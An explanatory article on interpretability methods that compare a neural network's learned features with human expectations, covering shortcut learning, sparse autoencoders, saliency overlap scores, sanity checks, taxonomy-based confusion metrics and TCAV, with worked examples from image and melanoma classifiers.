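# Tools for checking whether a model's learned features match the features people expect

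## What a feature check compares

Engineers who train a neural network choose the data and the goal, but training determines which properties of a photograph or a sentence the network will rely on, and it leaves no record of them. In a feature check, people state which properties the model ought to use, look inside it to try to find the properties it does use, and compare the two. Accuracy on test data cannot replace this check, because a property that is a bad reason for an answer often accompanies that answer as reliably in the test data as in the training data.

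In the classic case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other used an older method, Fisher vectors, which summarizes an image as statistics about its small patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

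Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed saliency maps. A saliency map gives every pixel (or word) a score that estimates how much it mattered to one output. The network's maps were brightest on the horse and rider. The other classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, on a copyright tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, a photo site where horse pictures very often had a watermark, and that for years neither the benchmark's organisers nor the people competing on it noticed.

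A bright patch on a heatmap only suggests that a classifier relies on that part of the picture, so the researchers tested this by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's decision hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also labeled a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the picture.

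The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that became famous around 1900 because it could supposedly count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was picking up subtle facial expressions from the people asking the questions, and failed when it could not see their faces. Like those expressions, the copyright tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a proper reason for it.

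### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A saliency map shows where in the input the evidence was, but to find out what the model computed from it, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the model. A neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A layer of *d* neurons turns each input into a list of *d* numbers, which is a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents somewhere in that space. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but more often a direction does, meaning a particular mix of neurons whose activations rise together as the property gets stronger.

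Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours stored in two neurons. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron goes up for red and down for both green and blue, which makes it hard to tell what that neuron stands for by watching it alone. Packing more features into a layer than it has neurons is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in very small networks, where polysemantic neurons formed much as they do in real ones. Polysemantic neurons can also form even when there is enough room for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two features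 at right angles to each other produce them if their directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations *h* as a much longer list *z*, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

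The function *f* is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises a *z* with many nonzero entries. After training, each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one learned feature. The SAEs used in *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for browsing such features, map 2,304 activation values from the language model Gemma-2-2b to 16,384 features.

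We can work through the colour example by hand if the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are the three colour arrows and the biases are zero. For the red input (1, 0), the encoder's products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so *z* is (1, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1, 0). Red and blue together give activations of (0.5, −0.87) and a *z* of (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has the right two colours, each at half strength. If all three colours are present equally, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same as no colour, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The method depends on features being rare enough that they seldom occur together.

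An SAE's features also come without names, as do all other units. A unit is any internal component whose activation can be read, such as a neuron, a channel or an SAE feature. To label a unit, researchers usually collect its activating examples, the inputs on which it responds most strongly, and write a short description of what they have in common. Increasingly, one language model, the explainer, writes the description, and another, the scorer, tests how well the description predicts the unit's activity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They treat every description as a hypothesis and rate a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

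### The four steps of a check

Dermatologists wrote down what they expect melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, to look like long before there were neural networks to check. Before the 1980s, doctors relied on gross signs such as ulceration and bleeding. According to *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, American dermatologists popularised four criteria under the letters ABCD in the mid-1980s. A fifth letter was added later. The table gives the rule as the American Academy of Dermatology words it for the public in *What to look for*, next to the phrases that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) wrote for an audit of a melanoma model in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. The last two columns, taken from the medical review *Melanoma Skin Cancer* (Caraviello, Nazzaro and colleagues, 2025), give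 each sign's sensitivity, which is the share of melanomas that show it, and its specificity, which is the share of other lesions that lack it.

| Letter | What to look for | Phrase for the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, asymmetry | One half is unlike the other | asymmetric lesion | 57% | 72% |
| B, border | Irregular, scalloped or poorly defined edge | ragged border | 57% | 71% |
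| C, colour | Varying colours from one area to the next | blue-white veil | 65% | 59% |
| D, diameter | Usually over 6 mm, but can be smaller | large lesion | 90% | 63% |
| E, evolving | Changing, or different from the other spots | crusty surface | 84% | 90% |

The first step is to state the **expected features**. A concept is any property that people can name or show by examples. It becomes an expected feature when someone states, before looking inside the model, that the model should use it (valid) or should not (spurious). Dreyer and colleagues listed both kinds, and their spurious features included hairs, band-aids, rulers and reddish skin.

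Saliency maps, activating examples and SAEs **expose the learned features**. The next step is **scoring the match**. A match score measures how well a unit's activity agrees with the presence of a concept. For example, a unit that is active on most ragged lesions and few smooth ones would score high for "ragged border".

That doesn't show whether the diagnosis depends on the unit, so the last step is **testing whether the matched feature drives the output**. Researchers switch the feature off (ablation) or turn it up (steering) to see how the answer changes. Cutting out the copyright tag was a test of this kind, done on the picture instead of inside the model. Many checks stop before this step, so their conclusions should be more limited. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it in the activations" to "it predicts behaviour the explanation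 was never fitted to". Causal use is the fifth level, and a match score alone is not enough to establish it.

A check can itself be wrong. To test one, researchers can plant a feature in a model by deliberately training in a shortcut or behaviour, so that they know the right result in advance.

### What can come out

Dreyer and colleagues studied the class "ox" in a ResNet50, an ordinary image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their work includes examples of most of the possible results.

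Some features are both *expected and found*. For example, some neurons that mattered for "ox" matched curved horns and short, rough fur, which is the desired result. A match with something on the spurious list also belongs in this category, but is undesirable.

*Expected but missing.* No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which Dreyer and colleagues took as a sign that more training data might help. They may be right, but a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the tool may be too simple to read information that the model holds. Shi and colleagues work out a case in which one neuron stores two rare features, one as +1 and the other as −1. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained to read a concept from the activations, can never explain more than half of the variance of either feature. If each is present 1% of the time, a readout with a ReLU explains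 about 99%. SAEs have a similar problem, since they may split one concept across several features or let a specialised feature absorb part of a general one.

A feature check can find features that people did not expect. Some neurons that mattered for "ox" matched none of the prepared phrases. When the researchers looked by hand at the examples that activated these neurons, they found palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which correlate with oxen in the training photographs. The deep network in the horse study recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the image edges, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they went through the maps by hand, and found it only after an algorithm sorted the maps into clusters.

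A check may find a feature that the model appears not to use. For example, a unit may track ragged borders reliably, yet switching it off changes none of the model's diagnoses. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that the model represents the border but ignores it, because a network with a second route to the same answer can lose a feature it normally uses and show no change.

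### What an expectation can look like

People can state an expectation in several forms, and the choice decides much of what the check is able to notice.

The most literal comparison uses marked regions. Someone draws a box or outline around the part of the image that ought to matter, and the check measures how much of the saliency falls inside. The PASCAL photographs came with boxes around every object, so the horse study could make this comparison with little extra work. Without such boxes, a person has to mark every image. A region also marks only the location of the expected evidence. On a skin photograph, asymmetry, border and colour all lie within the same outline, so a saliency map that stays inside it cannot show which of them the model used, if any.

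Example sets get closer to the property itself. A researcher collects pictures of lesions with ragged borders and pictures of other lesions, then computes a concept activation vector, the direction in activation space that separates the two groups. This works for properties that are easier to show than to describe, but clean examples can be hard to find. If the ragged lesions are also the large ones, the direction will mix border with size, and the calculation won't reveal the problem.

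A team can write a hundred text phrases in an afternoon. But comparing phrases with images requires a model such as CLIP, which places both in one shared space where a phrase can be near or far from a picture. The model's errors carry over to the check. For skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on medical images. Words are also ambiguous, and Li and colleagues give the example of "interest", which might mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention.

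Taxonomies describe how concepts relate. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) used the class hierarchy of the image collection CIFAR-100 (121 nodes on three levels), the lexical database WordNet and medical disease codes. Experts have already built these taxonomies and many people share them, so most of the remaining work is mapping the model's outputs onto the nodes. Researchers can use a taxonomy to check whether a model confuses an oak with a maple or with an elephant, but not to decide which evidence the model should use to recognise an oak.

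Professional rules such as ABCDE draw on decades of clinical experience, but they were written for people, and the last two rows of the table show criteria that a model can't easily apply to a photograph. "Evolving" means that a spot changes over time or looks unlike the patient's others. One photograph of one lesion shows neither, so "crusty surface" stands in for it. To judge a diameter of 6 millimetres, a model needs either pictures all taken at the same magnification or something in the frame that gives the scale, such as a ruler, but rulers are on the spurious list.

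### When the expectation is at fault

A mismatch between the model and the expectation does not show which of them is wrong. In Boggust and colleagues' study, a classifier divided its probability for one test image among shark, whale and dolphin. Under the CIFAR-100 scheme that is a serious confusion, since sharks are fish and whales and dolphins are aquatic mammals. But the gills and blowholes that distinguish them barely show in such small pictures, and "large ocean animal" would be a good category for many purposes. The same researchers had medical experts compare a hospital dataset's labels with the World Health Organization's disease codes. Some discrepancies pointed to known flaws in the codes, several of which the WHO has since addressed.

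ABCDE has the same weakness. Its makers meant it as a memory aid to alert the public and health workers to early melanoma, not as a definition of the disease. Caraviello and colleagues note that nodular melanomas, about 15% of all melanomas, commonly lack the ABCD features, as do unpigmented and desmoplastic melanomas. The rule works even less well on small lesions. In *Melanocytic lesions ≤ 6mm*, a Brazilian series of 481 lesions, 46.3% of the melanomas were asymmetric, compared with 43.9% of the other lesions, and 45.5% had irregular borders, compared with 42.5%. Even for new or changed appearance, the best overall sign in the table, the figures were 42.3% and 39.9%. Doctors using a dermatoscope had suspected melanoma in 90% of these lesions, so this is a harder test than one among ordinary moles. Still, a model that ignored asymmetry in small lesions would fail a check against the rule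 but lose very little accuracy.

For melanoma, at least, biopsy results provide an independent standard. If a check finds a feature that no dermatologist listed, and the feature still predicts biopsy results at other hospitals, with different cameras and no rulers in the frame, the list probably needs another entry. Otherwise, the feature was an artifact of the original images, such as a copyright tag.

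## Comparing a model's evidence and errors with human annotations

Two kinds of check work without interpreting individual units. One compares the part of the input that a saliency map highlights with the part that a person marked. The other compares the model's mistakes with a taxonomy to see whether the model mixes up things that people also consider similar. People used to make both comparisons by eye, one picture at a time, but a computer can make them for a whole dataset with a few simple formulas.

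### Measuring overlap with a marked region

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, treat each side of the comparison as a set. *G* is the set of pixels or words that a person marked (the "ground truth"), and *S* is the set that the saliency method picks out. They compute three scores from them, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

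Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the annotation that the map covers. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the map that lies inside the annotation. Intersection over union (IoU) is the strictest of the three and reaches 1 only if the map and the annotation are identical. Suppose a person marked 40 pixels, the map highlights 50, and 20 pixels are in both. The union has 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 pixels, so IoU is 20/70 ≈ 0.29, GTC is 20/40 = 0.5 and SC is 20/50 = 0.4.

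Most saliency methods give every pixel a continuous score, so someone has to choose a cutoff to define the set *S*. For photographs, Boggust and colleagues mostly used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one picture, and they kept the five patches that most favoured the predicted class. A stricter cutoff usually raises SC and lowers GTC. Some cutoffs also limit how high the scores can go. If the cutoff always keeps the top 5% of pixels and the box fills half the picture, GTC can't exceed 0.1. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores across saliency methods or cutoffs.

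Sorting images and texts by these scores, and by whether the model was right, revealed eight recurring patterns. The examples here come from an ImageNet classifier.

| Overlap | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned*: nearly every pixel in the box counts towards "trailer truck" | *Confuser*: the label is "moped", the answer is "motor scooter" |
| High SC, low GTC | *Sufficient subset*: a tyre is enough for "tractor" | *Insufficient subset*: the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart lead to "whippet" |
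| High GTC, low SC | *Context dependent*: the streetcar and its tracks both count | *Context confusion*: a field beside a trailer truck leads to "harvester" |
| Low IoU | *Sufficient context*: a helmet is enough for "snowmobile" | *Distractor*: a church behind a moped leads to "church" |

IoU cannot exceed the lower of the other two scores, so the tractor's tyre also gets a low IoU. Filtering on IoU alone therefore mixes such cases with the snowmobile helmet, even though the helmet, unlike the tyre, is not part of the vehicle.

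The errors in the right-hand column also call for different responses. The moped and church errors are mostly the fault of the labels, since "motor scooter" is a defensible answer and the church is in the picture.

### Two sessions with users

Boggust and colleagues tried the method with a dermatologist, who spent 30 minutes looking at a melanoma classifier. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on malignant and benign lesions) was 0.82. The annotations were outlines of the lesions. The human-aligned cases reassured the dermatologist at first. The dermatologist also wasn't very worried by cases where the map extended onto the surrounding skin, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented border and the model might have detected changes that doctors miss.

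In many of the sufficient context and distractor cases, the map fell on distant skin or on artifacts in the photograph. Some of those artifacts occurred only in the dataset's benign images. The dermatologist would have tolerated a few such cases, but said "I would discard the model" because there were too many.

The other user was a machine learning researcher who had helped develop a saliency method called sufficient input subsets. It looks for a small set of words that is enough for the model to reach its answer with 85% confidence. The researcher's team had originally tested it by skimming a large unsorted file of beer reviews, in which annotators had marked the sentences about each beer's appearance. With the reviews sorted into the eight patterns, the researcher took 45 minutes to find several things the team had missed or been slow to notice. For example, the single word "beautiful"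 was enough for the model to predict a high appearance score, though it could equally describe a taste. Some reviews also had incomplete or wrong annotations, which the team had never noticed.

Each session was a guided conversation with one person, and nobody ran the same sessions without the tool. The sessions are good evidence that sorting can reveal a problem quickly. They didn't measure how many problems a user would still miss, and user studies on models with planted shortcuts are a better way to find out.

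Users can also apply the scores in reverse. They paint over part of a picture, and the tool lists the classes whose saliency maps overlap the painted area most. Painting only a dog's snout still brought up dog breeds. ImageNet has no class for hands, but painting a person's hand brought up "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", so the classifier may have learned to associate hands with those objects.

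### Accurate models with little overlap

More recent measurements suggest that low overlap is common even in very accurate models. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 image models with 7 million to 303 million parameters, using five saliency methods on three datasets with masks. For one score, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and calculated the share that fell inside it. Because the two sets are the same size, this score equals both GTC and SC.

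On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and others, the models had an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00. (AUC measures how well a model separates two classes; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Their average overlap scores were 0.20 to 0.38. The masks cover about 18% of an image, so a random ranking of the pixels would score about 0.18, and some of the maps scored only slightly higher. On X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the AUC was 0.77 to 0.87 and the overlap was 0.009 to 0.033. Those masks cover 1.4% of the image, so the overlap was about what chance would give. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in most comparisons.

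Cedro and Chlebus suspect that the models rely on cues outside the masks, though they add that when a mask is very small, even a small location error can sharply lower the overlap score. Both explanations are plausible. The overlap score alone doesn't show whether the model uses a shortcut, the map misrepresents the model, or the mask leaves out good evidence.

### Whether the map reflects the model

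MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* reports Boggust's own caution that Shared Interest is only as good as the saliency method behind it. There was already reason to worry about some of those methods, because their maps can look very similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. On a photo with one clear object, an edge detector could easily get a fairly high overlap score.

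*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests of whether a saliency method depends on the model. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and recomputes the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should differ from the original. The second test trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. If its maps match those of the network trained on the correct labels, the method can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

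Two methods passed, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. The plain gradient estimates how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their influence on the class score. Guided Backprop failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. It also computes a gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner.

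Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird, so a person looking at it would have noticed little difference. But the signs of the map's values had changed. A rank correlation that accounted for signs fell to zero almost immediately, while one that ignored them did not.

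Since then, several groups have found faults in the randomisation test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's map may correctly highlight it. They built tasks in which they knew the correct map and expected a random network to miss it. In one task, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this time, because its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

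Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the test favours noisy methods, because one noisy map never resembles another, and so pure noise does very well. Second, randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so an accurate map won't highlight it before or after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered highlighted regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of its result in 2018. They still agree that a good map should depend on the model, but they conclude that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods.

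The result can even depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the maps from a method called SplitLRP before and after. The similarity was about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, so the method seemed to ignore those layers completely, but it was 0.45 to 0.56 on a third. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one fix that reduces the effect of noise by sampling and another that removes the similarity measure.

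Despite its faults, the test can catch a problem that overlap scores miss. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, ran it on Grad-CAM and on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. With the classifier layer randomised, the correlation with the original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. By Binder and colleagues' argument, part of that 0.75 is legitimate, since the lower layers were still intact. But SmoothGrad's original maps had pointed to the diseased spots more often, so choosing between the methods by overlap would have favoured the one whose maps depended less on what the classifier had learned.

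Passing a comparison of maps is no guarantee either, because two similar maps may come from very different calculations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared trained and randomised networks by their maps and by the paths their computations took from output to input. For individual images, the two comparisons were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19.

A more direct approach is to delete the parts of the input that an explanation highlights and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used this test on a classifier of breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. In their example of a malignant case, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and a doctor might have found any of those maps convincing. But the methods' deletion scores,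 averaged over the test set, differed widely. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a method called GMAR about 0.445, while deleting patches at random scored 0.512.

Poolpol and colleagues got those figures by blocking the patches inside the network's attention computation. When they painted the patches black instead, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and random deletion scored 0.355. Black squares probably look so unlike a real scan that the model's confidence collapses wherever they are. A deletion test is worth running before trusting an overlap score, but it has to include random deletion to show whether the test can distinguish anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a complementary test that keeps only the top features and measures how much of the prediction is lost.

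### Whether the box marks a person's reasons

Annotators usually draw a box around the object that the label names, but the evidence they would use to recognise it may be only part of the box or may extend outside it. Boggust and colleagues give two examples in *Shared Interest*. A person can recognise a dog from its face alone, but a model that does the same gets a low GTC. A person may need to see the player or the rink to recognise a small black disc as a hockey puck, but a model that also uses the rink gets a low SC.

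*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that if a classifier relies on the background, an accurate saliency map will get a lower overlap score than an inaccurate map that highlights the annotated object. Choosing the saliency method with the best overlap can therefore hide the shortcut that the check was supposed to find.

Text annotations have a similar problem. Annotators marked whole sentences in the beer reviews, including words such as "the" and "is" that aren't needed to judge a beer. In principle, annotators could mark only what they rely on, but this takes more work, and most real-world datasets don't even have boxes.

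Overlap scores are therefore much better for choosing which images a person should look at than for grading a model. In the melanoma session, the scores grouped the low-overlap images, but a dermatologist was needed to recognize that surrounding skin could be a good reason for a diagnosis and that the artifacts were a bad one.

### Comparing confusions with a taxonomy

*Abstraction Alignment*, also led by Boggust, needs no saliency map. It works from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, and checks whether a taxonomy makes sense of the model's hesitation. The taxonomy has to be a graph that runs from specific concepts up to general ones without loops. Boggust and colleagues process each input as follows:

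1. Set the value of every node in the graph to zero.
2. Give each node that corresponds to one of the model's answers the probability of that answer.
3. Go through the levels from the bottom to the top, adding the values of each node's children to its own.

Say a classifier gives a picture 0.4 for oak, 0.4 for maple and 0.2 for bus. After the third step, "tree" has 0.8 and "vehicle" has 0.2. We can measure how undecided the model is at each level with entropy, which is zero if one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

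$$H(V) = -\sum_{v \in V} v \log v$$

The entropy is 1.52 bits for the three specific answers and 0.72 bits for "tree" against "vehicle". Moving up one level therefore removes 0.80 bits, just over half of the uncertainty. If the three answers had been an oak, a bus and a mushroom in the same proportions, moving up would have removed none of it.

The first of the three metrics, *abstraction match*, is this drop in entropy averaged over a set of inputs *D*. For input *i*, *H*<sub>i</sub>(low) is the entropy of the node values at the lower level, and *H*<sub>i</sub>(high) is the entropy at the higher one:

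$$M = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\big(H_i(\text{low}) - H_i(\text{high})\big)$$

*Subgraph preference* compares two parts of the graph, *a* and *b*. It is the share of inputs for which the highest value in the first part is larger than the highest value in the second. With *v*<sub>ik</sub> for the value of node *k* on input *i*:

$$P(a, b) = \frac{\big|\{\, i \in D : \max_{k \in a} v_{ik} > \max_{k \in b} v_{ik} \,\}\big|}{|D|}$$

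*Concept co-confusion* measures how often, and how evenly, the model divides its probability between two particular concepts, *k* and *m*:

$$C(k, m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \frac{H(v_{ik}, v_{im})}{H(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})}$$

For a single image, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 give a co-confusion of 0.97, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. The denominator is meant to be the largest possible entropy for a pair, but the formula as written can give slightly more than 1 when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. For example, oak and maple at 0.4 each give 1.06. This hardly matters for ranking pairs, which is how the tool uses the metric.

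### What the taxonomy checks found

The first study used a small image classifier with an accuracy of 67.7% on CIFAR-100. For nearly half of the test images, the model was confident in either a single class or a single more general concept, but those images accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of all its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. So most of the errors were not harmless confusions between similar classes, such as oak and maple. The model did best on people, where moving up from the classes "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" to a more general concept removed 74% of the entropy.

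The taxonomy caused some of the mismatches. CIFAR-100 has exactly five classes in every group, so it splits vehicles into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. A model that gives similar probabilities to vehicles from different groups scores poorly, even though its uncertainty is reasonable.

In the second study, Boggust and colleagues tested how specific language models' answers are. They had five older models (versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) fill in blanks such as "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in ___". The usual benchmark compares one specific answer, "Alberta", with one general answer, "Canada". On locations, the smaller BERT model preferred the specific answer 49% of the time. The figure rose to 96% when they used WordNet's hierarchy to compare the specific answer and everything below it with everything above it.

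Another comparison set correct answers at any level against all other answers that fit the task. For occupations, the same BERT model preferred a correct answer less than 1% of the time. This figure is not an accuracy. It is low partly because subgraph preference compares the highest value from each set, and there are far more wrong occupations than right ones.

Three language model experts also explored the results interactively. In one case the correct occupation was "composer" and a model answered "photographer". The usual benchmark would count this as wrong, but all of the model's probability was on kinds of artist. One expert suggested using this to improve the output, by having a model give the most specific answer that passes a confidence threshold. The experts were less happy to find that lawyers and painters had a high co-confusion, and that "professional" got some probability in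 all 4,994 sentences. They suspected that both came from word patterns in the training data.

In the third study, four specialists in medical coding examined a dataset rather than a model. The dataset, MIMIC-III, is a set of hospital records that developers use to train systems that assign disease codes automatically. The taxonomy was ICD-9, an older edition of the WHO's disease codes, with 21,116 nodes on seven levels. For each of 3,372 patient notes, a node's value was the number of assigned codes at or below it.

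The coders were reassured that codes for hormonal and metabolic diseases often appeared with high blood pressure, since many people with diabetes develop it. But there were very few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on these records might do badly in a maternity clinic. The coders also objected to the number of "other" and "unspecified" codes. Coders are supposed to ask the doctor for details and assign the most specific code they can, partly because insurers want it, but a model would learn from these records to use vague ones. The vague codes are partly due to ICD-9 itself, which offers catch-all codes alongside the specific ones. The WHO made the codes more specific in the next edition.

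The human evidence is again limited. Seven experts took part in the two interview studies, and nobody compared the tool with another method for the same task.

### What confusion reveals about a model's concepts

Abstraction alignment rests on the assumption that a model confuses things because it represents them as similar. This is reasonable on average and explains the oaks and maples well. However, a model can also divide its probability for other reasons. A photo may contain two objects, or a sentence about a journalist may also fit a photographer, since journalists often take photographs. Boggust and colleagues argue that the source of the uncertainty doesn't matter because it affects the model's behaviour either way. That argument works for predicting mistakes but is weaker for learning what the model represents internally.

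A model's probabilities can also change while its internal layers stay the same, because developers often rescale its final scores to make its confidence more realistic. If they square each probability in the oak example and rescale the results to add up to 1, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, and abstraction match rises from 0.80 to 0.89 bits.

The method also cannot show which features the model used when its prediction is confident and correct. If the model gives "oak" a probability of 1, the entropy is zero at every level, whether it recognised the leaves or a sign with the tree's name. The method will therefore miss a shortcut that works perfectly on the test data.

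Even a clear pattern of confusion does not establish its cause. The CIFAR-100 classifier divided its probability for one image among unrelated concepts, including elephants and mushrooms. Boggust and colleagues suggest that it may have linked the two because both are grey. Testing this would require looking for the colour in the model's activations, for instance with a concept activation vector for "grey".

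## Testing a model for concepts the user names

The simplest way to look for a concept such as "grey" in a model's activations is to train a linear probe. A researcher collects some pictures that show the concept and some that don't, runs them through the model and records the activations *h* at one layer. The probe learns a weight for each neuron, *w*, and a constant, *b*, to estimate the probability that the concept is present:

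$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe's accuracy on new pictures measures how well a linear formula can read the concept from that layer. If half of the pictures show the concept, guessing would give 50% accuracy. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) compared the layers of image classifiers this way. Colours were easy to read at every layer, while people and objects became easier to read in later layers.

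A probe may detect a concept that the model does not use. For example, if one neuron tracks grass but the final layer multiplies that neuron's output by zero, a probe could still detect grass perfectly. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this happens in real models. In one earlier study, probes accurately recovered concepts that were irrelevant to the model's task. In another, removing a property from the activations often did not change the model's predictions.

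### Measuring a concept's effect on the answer

Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to test whether a model uses a concept. Their standard example is whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier.

1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos. Thirty photos of a concept were enough in some of their tests.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV), *v*, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped photos and scaled to length 1.
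3. For each zebra photo *x*, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along *v*.
4. Count the share of zebra photos for which it would rise.
5. Repeat with other random photos, and check that the result differs from what a meaningless direction would give.

The third step is a directional derivative. If *g<sub>k</sub>* is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score for class *k*, the sensitivity of photo *x* is

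$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \varepsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇*g<sub>k</sub>* lists how strongly each neuron affects the score at that point. With *X<sub>k</sub>* for the set of photos in the class, the fourth step gives

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost all the photos towards "zebra", a score near 0 means it pushes almost all away, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

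In an example with two neurons, the average activations are (5, 4) for striped photos and (1, 1) for random ones. To keep the arithmetic short, *v* here is the direction from the random average to the striped average, which some researchers use instead of training a classifier. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing by its length gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). With the same striped photos and another batch of random photos that averages (2, 0), *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

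| Zebra photo | Gradient | Sensitivity, first batch | Sensitivity, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | (3, −2) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The fifth step is necessary because any set of photos produces a direction, even if the photos have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues typically repeated the calculation 500 times with different random photos, and kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. This test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues compare the scores with those of directions trained only on random photos.

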